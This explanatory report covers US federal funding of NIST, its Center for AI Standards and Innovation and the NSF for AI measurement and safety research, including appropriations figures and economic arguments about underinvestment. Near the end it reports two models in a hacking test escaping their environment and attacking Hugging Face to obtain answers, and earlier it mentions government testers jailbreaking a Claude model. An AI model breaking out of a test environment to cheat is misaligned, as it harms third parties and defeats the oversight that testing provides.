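# Federal funding of NIST and the science agencies for AI measurement and safety research, and its claimed benefits for innovation

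## What NIST and the NSF fund, and what is claimed for it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are US government agencies that support research on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and keep them from causing harm. NIST does much of this work in its own laboratories, while the NSF funds universities and other outside groups. Both agencies are far older than today's AI industry, and most of their work is unrelated to AI.

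Supporters of this spending say that it protects the public. Many also say that it speeds up American innovation because shared tests make research more efficient, safety methods end up in products, and customers buy sooner when they trust what they are buying. The second claim is less obvious, since critics more often say that safety work slows an industry down.

### The two agencies

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Its mission, as quoted in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through better measurement, standards and technology. It keeps the national standards of measurement and gives others the means to measure consistently with them. It is not a regulator, so it does not license products or fine companies, and its guidance on AI is voluntary. Its more typical output is calibration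 services, in which it checks a customer's instrument against its own, and reference materials. Szakal's *NIST Strategy Overview* (2026) counts nearly 600 of these services and over 1,100 of the materials.

NIST's own employees do most of its research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,729 positions for 2026, 93 of them for AI. In the program that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, pay and benefits came to about $76 million in 2025, compared with $11.6 million in grants. NIST does run two sizeable programs in which outside groups do the work, but those serve manufacturers.

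Unlike NIST, the NSF "does not operate its own laboratories", polar operations aside. Congress created it in 1950 as an independent agency for science and engineering outside medicine. By its own count, it makes about 11,000 competitive awards a year across some 1,900 institutions and supplies about a quarter of all federal support for basic research at American colleges and universities. Many of the officials who choose among proposals are researchers on temporary leave from their home institutions.

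When Congress funds AI work at NIST, it mostly pays government scientists to do an assigned task. At the NSF, the money goes to whatever good ideas researchers propose within a broad topic, and nobody can predict what those will be. A success at one agency is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Measuring sulfur and measuring AI

Measurement science, or metrology, is research on how to measure something reliably. It covers units, test methods, reference data and estimates of uncertainty, meaning how far off a measured value might be.

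Sulfur in diesel fuel is a simple example. Burning it produces sulfur dioxide, which harms people who inhale it and causes acid rain. Sulfur also damages the catalysts that clean a vehicle's exhaust. The United States therefore limits sulfur in diesel for road vehicles to 15 parts per million by mass, according to NIST. To meet that limit, a refinery has to measure sulfur accurately enough to distinguish 14 parts per million from 16.

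NIST helps by selling bottles of diesel whose sulfur content it has carefully measured. In *Determination of Trace Sulfur in Biodiesel and Diesel Standard Reference Materials*, Christopher, Long and colleagues (2013) measured the sulfur in one such product at 9.06 micrograms per gram, give or take 0.13. They used isotope dilution. The chemist adds a known amount of sulfur with an unusual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element that differ in weight), lets it blend with the sulfur in the fuel, and uses the ratio of isotopes in the blend to calculate how much sulfur the fuel originally contained. Spilling some of the sample after blending has little effect on the result, because the ratio stays the same.

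A testing laboratory buys the bottle and runs the fuel through its own instrument. If the instrument reads 9.9, it is reading high, and the laboratory can correct it. *Economic Impact of Standard Reference Materials for Sulfur in Fossil Fuels* (Martin, Gallaher and O'Connor, 2000), a study that NIST commissioned, describes how firms that make commercial reference materials check them against NIST's, and how laboratories then use the commercial ones for routine work. It estimates that NIST's materials make sulfur measurement more accurate by a factor of about 1.75 for petroleum and 1.25 for coal. This accuracy saves refiners money, because a refiner who cannot trust the reading has to take out more sulfur than the law requires.

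In a hypothetical test, a language model answers 200 science questions and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 20 percent. The standard error, which measures how much that rate would vary by chance, is usually calculated as √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, from about 14.5 to 25.5 percent. Another model that got 16 percent wrong might therefore be no better.

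NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes two measures of a model's performance. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 200 questions in particular, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. The only source of chance in benchmark accuracy is that the model may answer the same question differently on another try. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. When NIST analyzed results from 22 models, it found that some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A customer could therefore be wrong to expect better answers from a model whose maker truthfully advertises a higher score.

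A bottle of diesel contains a definite amount of sulfur, but it is much less clear what the right answer would be for a quality like "mathematical reasoning". *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, uses the example of mathematical reasoning to explain construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A benchmark records how many math problems a model got right, and people then make claims about its reasoning. An AI evaluation is any structured test of what a system can do, how it fails or what risks it poses. Keller and colleagues, who work at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, concede that many current evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measure.

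Test questions may also leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem that fuel testers don't have. In July 2026 NIST launched a program to avoid this by testing models on data that their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Safety research and peer review

AI safety researchers work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Some try to keep systems behaving properly when their inputs are strange or hostile (robustness). Others study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer (interpretability), or try to make systems pursue the aims people intend for them (alignment). Others look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon.

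Safety research partly overlaps with evaluation. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is both, while testing how well it translates French is only evaluation. Developing a training method that makes a model more honest is safety research, even if it produces no new test.

It is harder to say how much safety research the government funds because the terms are not settled. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) notes that NIST's risk framework defines "safe" narrowly, as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and treats safety as only one part of trustworthiness, alongside reliability, security, privacy and several other qualities. Others prefer "assurance" or "security" for much of the same work, so counting only the funding labeled "safety" will miss some of it.

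Journals use peer review, in which other specialists in the field judge research, to decide what to publish. The NSF uses it to help decide what to fund, so its reviewers judge plans rather than results. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation* outlines a procedure in which staff check that a proposal is complete and outside experts then assess it. About 50,000 people a year review proposals for the NSF. Program officers then recommend which proposals to fund. The House Science Committee puts the success rate for competitive awards at 18 percent.

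### The claim in its supporters' words

Twenty-six organizations wrote on April 21, 2026, to the four members of Congress who lead the House Appropriations Committee and the subcommittee that funds NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, signed first. The organizations asked Congress to increase NIST's funding, including for CAISI. Their main argument was that by investing in NIST's ability to measure what AI systems can do, where they fall short and what risks they pose, the country can protect people from harm and also "build public trust in AI to foster continued innovation".

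The signers include universities (Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley), groups that work mainly on AI risk, such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, think tanks (the Institute for Progress, Third Way), a software trade association, the business-software company Workday and a few AI start-ups. Some have an interest in the outcome, since universities compete for federal research money and at least one of the start-ups, Trustible, sells tools for managing AI risk. None of the companies that build the most capable models signed in its own name, though Anthropic had signed the previous year's version, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025). That letter has the same sentence about trust and innovation, but it opens with the need to keep AI out of the hands of people who would misuse it, while the 2026 letter opens with America's technological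 edge.

As evidence, the 2026 signatories cite the "widespread adoption" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. They give no adoption figure, and their only footnote supports a budget number. This is normal for a two-page lobbying letter, but it means they offer little argument for their claim.

The letter also leaves out the NSF. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* is one source that makes the case for grants. It urges the White House science office and the NSF to set priorities for research on AI assurance and security. Its reasoning is that much of the expertise has moved from government laboratories to universities, start-ups and AI companies. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a broader claim in January 2026, after the House passed a spending bill with more money for NIST.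 MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* quotes him as saying that the investment "plants a seed that will grow a forest". The same bill paid for shared computing for AI researchers and for the bureau that polices chip exports, so the claimed benefits are not expected to come from measurement alone.

The Trump administration agrees with the advocates on this point, at least for CAISI. NIST writes in its budget submission that a larger CAISI "will accelerate AI innovation" and the adoption of American AI abroad.

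### The links in the chain

Between an appropriation and a richer country there are several steps, and the claim needs all of them:

1. The money produces tests and research findings that would otherwise not exist, or would come later.
2. Firms use them.
3. As a result, the firms' research becomes cheaper or their products become better.
4. Buyers adopt AI sooner than they would have done.
5. The United States gains, and the benefit does not simply go to foreign competitors or move from one American firm to another.

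A program can do well at the start of this chain and achieve nothing at the end, and this could easily go unnoticed. NIST's target for the proposed CAISI expansion, for example, is the number of evaluation reports that CAISI publishes on leading models, which it could meet even if no firm read them. The target is eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029.

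Supporters tend to focus on one step each. Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* is mostly about the cost of research and development. It argues that NIST does groundwork that no single firm has reason to do alone, which frees companies to build new applications and makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market. Robusto cites the internet as a precedent, because government agencies paid for the early network and its protocols and private firms built on them. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Brookings focuses on buyers and argues that companies that rush untested models to market will scare customers away. That is also plausible, though published test results can give customers a reason to stay away too.

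The benefits can also arise without every step. A hospital might read a government test report and buy a system with more confidence even if the developer ignored the report. A graduate student on an NSF grant might later join an AI company and use the same methods there, without any test or standard in between.

### Less harm and more innovation

The coalition claims both that the funding reduces harm and that it increases innovation. Both could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Martin and colleagues kept such benefits separate in the sulfur study, valuing the environmental benefit of more accurate measurement at about $78 million but leaving it out of their headline total, which is based on gains to industry.

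With AI, the two effects may even conflict. If a test shows that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons, and the developer delays its release by three months to fix the problem, the public is safer but the product is late. A better benchmark for chemistry questions could speed up research at a dozen companies without preventing any harm.

Brookings describes a case from November 2024, when the AI Safety Institute published its tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's researchers had got past the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. This is decent evidence that government testers can find weaknesses that matter for safety, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's research became cheaper or whether anyone bought the model sooner.

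## How much Congress provides and how it reaches researchers

For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion and told it to spend at least $55 million of that on AI research and measurement science. Up to $10 million of the $55 million was for CAISI. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion, but it mostly leaves the agency and its reviewers to decide how much of the NSF's money goes to AI safety research.

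The AI minimum is about 3 percent of NIST's total funding, and CAISI's share is about 0.5 percent. The total is a poor basis for judging either amount because more than a third of it is for outside projects that members of Congress picked.

### From request to law

NIST's budget starts in the executive branch, as Gates and Szakal explain in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The agency sends a request to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the administration's priorities and passes it to the White House budget office. The President then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own bill, the two chambers resolve their differences, and the President signs the result.

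The budget process takes so long that work on different years' budgets overlaps. In June 2026, the executive branch was still reviewing how NIST would spend its 2026 money, Congress was working on the 2027 bills, and the administration was preparing its 2028 request.

NIST's 2026 appropriation followed a fairly typical course, apart from the delay. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's research and standards work by $150 million. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and proposed $1.605 billion for the whole agency. A record-long government shutdown followed. Negotiators released a compromise on January 5, 2026, and it passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. President Trump signed it on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

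In March 2024, NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a coalition letter that Public Knowledge (2025) posted. For 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution instead of a regular spending bill. A continuing resolution keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level, so NIST's laboratory budget did not grow.

### Where the AI sums appear

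The $55 million is hard to find in the law itself. The text of the act, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $1,249,239,000 for NIST's "scientific and technical research and services", the account that pays for the laboratories. The paragraphs on NIST don't mention AI.

The amounts for AI are in the joint explanatory statement, in which the negotiators tell agencies how to divide the money. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement provides "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI much less and still comply, provided that it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work.

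The statement may also not be legally binding. The act gives it the same effect as a statement from a conference committee (the House and Senate members who traditionally reconcile two versions of a bill), and government auditors don't generally treat such statements as law unless an act explicitly adopts their terms. AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies* describes the act as codifying the statement, which suggests that every sum in it is now law, but the act's wording is weaker than that. Agencies nearly always follow such statements anyway, since the same committees write the next budget.

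The act does explicitly adopt one part of the statement, the list of local projects. It requires NIST to fund those projects in the amounts shown and forbids it to move the research projects' money elsewhere. A grant for one university's new laboratory equipment may therefore have a firmer legal basis than the national AI measurement program.

Secondhand accounts often get these sums wrong. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) writes that the bill allots "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, but $55 million is the minimum. Other accounts assign the whole $55 million to CAISI, more than five times its share. House members came closer in an April 2026 letter posted by ARI (2026), which lists $55 million for AI, including $10 million for CAISI, but omits that the $10 million is a maximum.

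NIST's own budget figures for 2026 are slightly higher, at $56 million for AI and $11 million for CAISI. The CAISI figure may be $1 million higher because the statement's amount is for expanding AI work through the center, not necessarily for everything the center does.

### Laboratory money and earmarks

ARI also correctly reports that the 2026 act raised NIST's funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but almost none of the increase went to NIST's own work. Most of it was for earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for particular projects at the request of individual members. NIST passes this money on to outside organizations, such as universities, and does not choose the projects.

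The table shows the budget with the earmarks taken out, using figures from Gates and Szakal.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

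Between 2025 and 2026 the total rose by 60 percent. Without earmarks it rose by 2 percent, and all of that increase was for repairing and maintaining NIST's buildings. Funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million.

Earmarks also distort comparisons with earlier years. NIST's research account had $1.080 billion in 2024 and lost $223 million, or 21 percent, in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The entire decrease came from earmarks, which the continuing resolution removed. The laboratories had about $857 million in both years.

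If the laboratory budget shrank in 2026, the money for more AI work had to come from other laboratory programs. NIST reports that its program for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology grew from $154 million in 2025 to $203 million in 2026. Its program for core metrology and measurement services, the oldest part of its work, shrank from $389 million to $332 million and lost 120 positions. Some of this shift could be relabeling, and not all of the growth was for AI. Still, NIST appears to have given up some other measurement work to do more on AI. An estimate of the benefits of AI measurement should subtract the value of that lost work.

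### From the agency to a researcher

After the President signs the act, each agency has to tell the appropriations committees how it will spend the money. Federal Budget IQ gives the deadline for these plans as March 9, 2026, 45 days after enactment. On June 16, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's plan as under executive branch review. NIST can pay its existing staff in the meantime, but it is harder to start a new project or hire for one until the plan is settled.

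The next step is an obligation, a legal commitment to pay someone, such as a signed contract or grant. In 2025 the program that includes AI received $154.1 million in new money and obligated $138.6 million. It had 385 positions, but its employees together worked the hours of only 319 full-time staff that year. NIST can't turn a larger appropriation into more measurement research until it finds people to do the work, and companies that pay far more also want to hire them.

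Congress lets NIST keep unspent money in its research account until the agency uses it, and NIST carried $81 million from that account into 2026. Money appropriated in one year may therefore pay for work in the next.

NIST then spends most of its AI money on salaries. NSF money goes through more steps before it reaches researchers. The NSF divides its research budget among its directorates, which cover broad fields such as engineering and computer science. Program officers in the directorates invite proposals, sometimes for a specific program such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funded research on the safety of machine learning. When a proposal succeeds, the university receives the grant, keeps part of it for overhead, and spends the rest on the professor's project, often on graduate students' pay.

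For 2026 Congress kept the NSF's research account level at $7.18 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. It cut the agency's total budget below the 2024 and 2025 level of $9.06 billion, mainly by reducing funding for education programs. The negotiators specified one sum for AI, $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing to study AI, whether or not they study its safety.

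### Slow grants and redirected money

The NSF was slow to release grants in 2026 despite a level budget. Congress usually gives the agency two years to commit its research money, so a late grant isn't necessarily a canceled one. But a professor who learns in November that a project has funding has missed the chance to recruit a graduate student for that academic year. A proposal to test one generation of AI models may also be out of date by the time the money arrives.

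Whether the NSF could redirect money to White House priorities was also in dispute. Congress had tried to limit this in the explanatory statement, which directs the agency to "equitably distribute funding" among its basic research directorates and the directorate that turns research into technology. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies funded by the bill may move resources only as it provides, and they need the committees' approval before cutting any program the statement lists.

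These rules leave room for argument because "equitably" doesn't specify an amount, and an agency can favor one topic over another inside a directorate without changing any total that Congress set. AI groups might gain from such a shift, since AI is one of the administration's priorities. In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion to boost AI in federally backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same day the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Using AI to do science is a different aim from making AI safe, so it is unclear how much of the $5 billion, if any, would help the work that advocates have in mind.

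The NSF also has no permanent head. Its acting head is due to leave at the end of 2026, according to AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026), and a Senate committee chair canceled a vote in November on the President's nominee, Jim O'Neill.

### The proposals for 2027

The administration wants more money for AI at NIST and less for almost everything else there. Its 2027 request would raise AI funding from $56 million to $73 million, with about $16 million of the increase for new work and the rest for inflation. Gates and Szakal show CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million, also an increase of $17 million, so the center would receive the entire increase and NIST's other AI research would stay at about $45 million.

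The laboratories as a whole would lose $115 million, or 14 percent. NIST lists cuts of $53 million to fundamental and applied metrology, $30 million to quantum technology and $20 million to biotechnology, with smaller cuts to cybersecurity, fire research and several other fields. Funding for measurement services, the program for calibrations and reference materials, would stay roughly level. The administration would also end the $175 million Manufacturing Extension Partnership, one of NIST's two programs for manufacturers.

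NIST plans to follow new guidance that could affect how widely the research spreads. The guidance bars the use of federal money for journal subscriptions, and for publishing results unless a law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The administration argues that taxpayers shouldn't pay for research and then pay again to publish and read it. The effect on AI evaluation may be small because NIST can put reports on its own website for free, but other researchers and firms have to find the test methods before they can use them.

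The administration requested a cut of 55 percent, or $4.8 billion, to the NSF's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That would leave about $4 billion. Congress rejected a similar request the year before.

House appropriators again refused to go that far, but their bill would still cut the NSF by 20 percent, to about $7 billion. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the $729 million the President requested. This is hard to see from the bill's $1.3 billion total for NIST, because the total includes $275 million in earmarks and the bill keeps the manufacturing program.

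The Senate committee published its draft on November 12, 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year it covers had begun. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, notes that the draft ended a long delay. It provides $8.8 billion for the NSF, slightly more than in 2026, and $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The NIST figure is lower than the House's, but the two totals may include different amounts of earmarks, so the difference doesn't show that the Senate would provide less for the laboratories.

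### The December 11 deadline

Congress had covered those weeks with another continuing resolution, which ran through December 11, 2026. The House passed it by 370 to 48. By late November, few people expected the regular bills to be ready by that date. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said everyone was talking about one more extension, into February or March.

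On December 8, House appropriators released a bill to extend funding through March 19, 2027. The bill also included full-year funding for veterans' programs, military construction and Congress, according to *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (Rosenberg, 2026). Senate leaders wanted a much larger package that attached defense, farm and health measures to an extension into early 2027. The two chambers were still pursuing different plans in the days before the deadline, according to CBS News' *House and Senate push ahead with different plans to avoid government shutdown*.

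Both plans, as their backers described them, would postpone the decision on the 2027 budgets of NIST and the NSF until after the new Congress takes office in January, with Democrats in control of the Senate. An extension at 2026 levels would spare the NSF the House's 20 percent cut for now, but NIST's CAISI would have to wait for its extra $17 million. If Congress passed neither plan and funding lapsed, most work at both agencies would stop.

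### Public and private money

These sums are far smaller than private investment in AI. The fiscal 2025 budget request put federal AI research outside defense at about $3.3 billion, and NIST's $56 million is less than 2 percent of that. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 33 times the federal figure, and the gap has almost certainly widened since.

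The comparison is rough. The private figure counts money that investors put into AI companies, much of which goes to computing power and sales instead of research. It also leaves out what large firms such as Google spend from their own revenue. Comparing spending on safety research and evaluation would be more useful here, but neither figure separates them out. Still, federal money on this scale cannot noticeably increase the total amount of AI research. If it speeds up innovation, it must do so by paying for things that companies need but don't fund themselves.

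Federal money also comes from defense agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, gets its money from the separate defense spending bill and pays universities and companies to work on problems its program managers choose. Its AI Forge is funded this way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a DARPA program, run with CAISI and the NSF, on interpretability, ways of controlling AI systems, and robustness against attack. Defense money can therefore pay for much the same research as an NSF grant, so a cut at one agency doesn't necessarily mean an equal cut for the field.

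### Bills to make the funding last

The Department of Commerce set up CAISI, and no law requires the department to keep it. Its budget depends on a sentence in an explanatory statement that negotiators rewrite every year. Several members of Congress want to make this work more secure through an authorization, a law that establishes a program and may suggest a sum for it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the furthest along. It would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

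Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 on February 26 with one other Republican and two Democrats. It would have the government develop AI standards, among other things. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, the first stage for any bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 3952*, 2026).

The Reliable AI Research Act, also a proposal, would put $10 million into prize competitions. A grant pays for a promising plan even if it fails, whereas in a prize competition researchers fund their own work and only the winners are paid. This protects taxpayers, but it favors teams that already have funds, and it works best when judges can tell clearly who has won. A fair prize for reliable AI would first require a sound test of reliability, the kind of test NIST is supposed to develop.

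Any of these bills would make it harder for a future administration to drop the work quietly, but none would guarantee funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for the NSF in 2026, but Congress appropriated less than half of that.

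## Why private firms are said to underinvest in tests and safety research

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Given that investment, it isn't obvious why taxpayers should pay for AI research. Supporters of federal funding usually answer that firms, however rich, have little reason to pay for some kinds of research. Economists call this a market failure, meaning that people acting in their own interest leave undone something whose total benefit exceeds its cost.

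### Why test methods are hard to profit from

Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, worked out a version of the argument that fits NIST closely, which is unsurprising, since Tassey was an economist there. It divides a typical industry's technology into three parts, all of which draw on basic science:

- Proprietary technology is what a company builds into its products and can mostly keep to itself.
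- Generic technology is the proof that an idea works, such as Bell Labs' demonstration of the transistor.
- Infratechnology consists of technical tools that a whole industry uses, such as test methods, reference data and the technical basis for standards.

NIST's diesel reference materials are infratechnology, and so is a benchmark that many AI companies use.

*The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott 2012), a report for NIST, calls infratechnologies, such as test methods, "quasi-public" goods. One person's use of a pure public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can shut out people who haven't paid. Any number of firms can use a test method at once, but its inventor can shut them out by keeping it secret. Secrecy, however, destroys much of the method's value. Link and Scott even write that infratechnologies have economic value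 only if firms use them uniformly and widely.

An AI company that invents a test of how often models make up facts can use it privately to improve its own model, but customers then can't use the test to compare that model with a rival's. If the company publishes the test, customers can make the comparison, but rivals get a useful tool for free. Either way, the company captures only part of what the test could be worth, so it has less reason to develop one.

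Tassey (2008), in *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure*, put the idea into an equation for how much new proprietary knowledge a firm gets from its research:

new knowledge = η × e^(−KN/RE) × RE^λ

RE is the firm's spending on applied research, and λ sets how strongly results respond to that spending. KN is the generic research that a new technology needs first. If KN is large compared with RE, the middle term is close to zero and the firm learns almost nothing. η is the quality of the industry's shared tools. It multiplies everything else, so better tests that raised η by 10 percent would give every firm 10 percent more knowledge for the same budget.

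This is how a program costing tens of millions of dollars could matter in an industry that spends hundreds of billions. The equation isn't evidence that any real test has had such an effect, and Tassey concedes that the necessary data are hard to collect. Tassey also treats η as constant over a technology's life, because industries rarely change a standard once they have adopted it. AI tests become outdated much faster, since models often master a benchmark within a year or two, so a government that wanted to keep η high would have to keep paying for new tests.

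### Twenty firms and a $10 million test

Suppose a new method for testing AI agents would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $2 million to each of 20 American firms. A firm that paid for it alone would lose $8 million, so no firm would develop it. Yet the method would be worth $40 million to the firms together, $30 million more than its cost. If the government pays, the country gains that $30 million, less whatever it costs to raise the tax money.

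Now suppose that one firm would gain $12 million, perhaps because it sells far more agents than the others. It would pay the $10 million for the method itself and come out $2 million ahead. If it published the method, the other 19 firms would benefit too. Federal money would then only replace the firm's own spending, which economists call crowding out. The government would spend $10 million to save one company $10 million, and the industry would end up with the same test.

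The total gain has risen to $50 million, but public funding is no longer justified. A study can therefore find large benefits from a government test program without showing that the program was necessary. Tassey makes a similar point about research in general. Society often gains much more from research than the firm that does it, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that firms underinvest. To succeed, public research has to complement private research instead of replacing it.

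Real firms could also split the cost. If six did, each would pay about $1.7 million for something worth $2 million to it. Every firm would rather have the others pay, but a deal is easier among a handful of companies than among hundreds, and only a handful build the most capable AI models. Rivalry makes firms less willing to pay. The company that stands to gain $12 million might still refuse if helping 19 competitors would cost it more than $2 million in lost sales.

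More than 90 organizations, including OpenAI and Palantir, backed NIST's request for extra AI money for fiscal 2025, according to Robusto. This support doesn't show whether companies would pay for tests themselves if NIST didn't provide them, because they would welcome free tests either way.

Link and Scott reviewed 17 economic studies of NIST programs, each of which had to judge what industry would have done without the agency. The analysts typically concluded that firms would have tried to replace NIST's work and partly succeeded. In the study of NIST's cholesterol standards, however, they assumed that industry would not have tried to develop such accurate measurements. In the study of the Baldrige program, which promotes quality management, they assumed that firms could have done just as well at their own expense. Such judgments rest heavily on interviews, often with only a few people.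 Link and Scott advise NIST to make sure that a significant gap exists before it starts a project.

They also list eight conditions that can lead firms to underinvest, some of which fit AI testing better than others. Two that fit are that a test method is hard to own as intellectual property and that AI products are so complex that buyers and sellers struggle to agree on how well they perform. The list also includes projects that need more capital than a firm can raise and projects that take many years to reach the market. Neither condition is much of an obstacle for the leading AI companies, which raise enormous sums and often release new research within months.

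### What is different about AI

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) predicts that companies will underinvest in three areas. Kraprayoon accepts that they will fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. The first area of underinvestment is understanding the unexpected abilities that appear as models grow, which takes expensive basic research with little immediate return. The second is protecting AI infrastructure from foreign governments, which may take years and which companies may fail to coordinate on. The third is interactions between AI agents from several companies, where it may be unclear who is liable if something goes wrong. Kraprayoon bases these predictions on companies' incentives and gives no spending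 figures for the three areas.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by Aaron Dorshow, starts from an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Without being told to, two models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers. Dorshow calls the science of finding and managing such risks a collective good, and blames its slow progress on the difficulty of the research and on competition, which pushes companies to put more capable models first.

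Only the competition is clearly a market failure. Government-funded scientists also find hard research hard, so its difficulty justifies public money only if it makes the returns so uncertain or distant that firms give up. The incident also illustrates a different economic problem from the one Dorshow emphasizes, because some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which wasn't running the test. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of its accidents tends to spend too little on preventing them. Subsidized research may help, but so would making the company pay for the damage.

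Competition discourages safety research because a developer that moves staff or computing power from capability to safety falls behind at once, while its rivals share in any general improvement in safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites several theoretical models of such races. Federal grants can pay for safety research without requiring any one company to slow down, though they wouldn't end the race.

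Other arguments are about who should do the testing. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House by staff of a national security think tank, says federal research has "institutional neutrality, continuity, and classification access".

Neutrality matters because developers now grade their own models. A company selling a model has reason to choose flattering tests and read unclear results favorably. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with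 its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The original report had overlooked the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback.

The government made neither correction. METR is a private organization, and Anthropic changed the rating itself. These cases support outside testing, but they don't show that the tester has to be a federal agency. Private evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything the public can't. NIST has the same weakness, because it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The government isn't entirely disinterested either, since the administration wants CAISI's work to help sell American AI abroad.

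Classified information gives the government a clearer advantage. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and some of that knowledge is secret. Officials can give private experts security clearances, but they still control access. This argument applies to a narrow set of tests, though, and does little to justify ordinary NSF grants to universities.

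### What companies already spend and publish

No leading developer publishes a reliable dollar figure for its safety research. The best substitute is an estimate by Anthropic, reported by Gan and based on best-effort labels, that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of that year. If half of that went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about $167 million in three months, or three times NIST's AI budget for the whole year.

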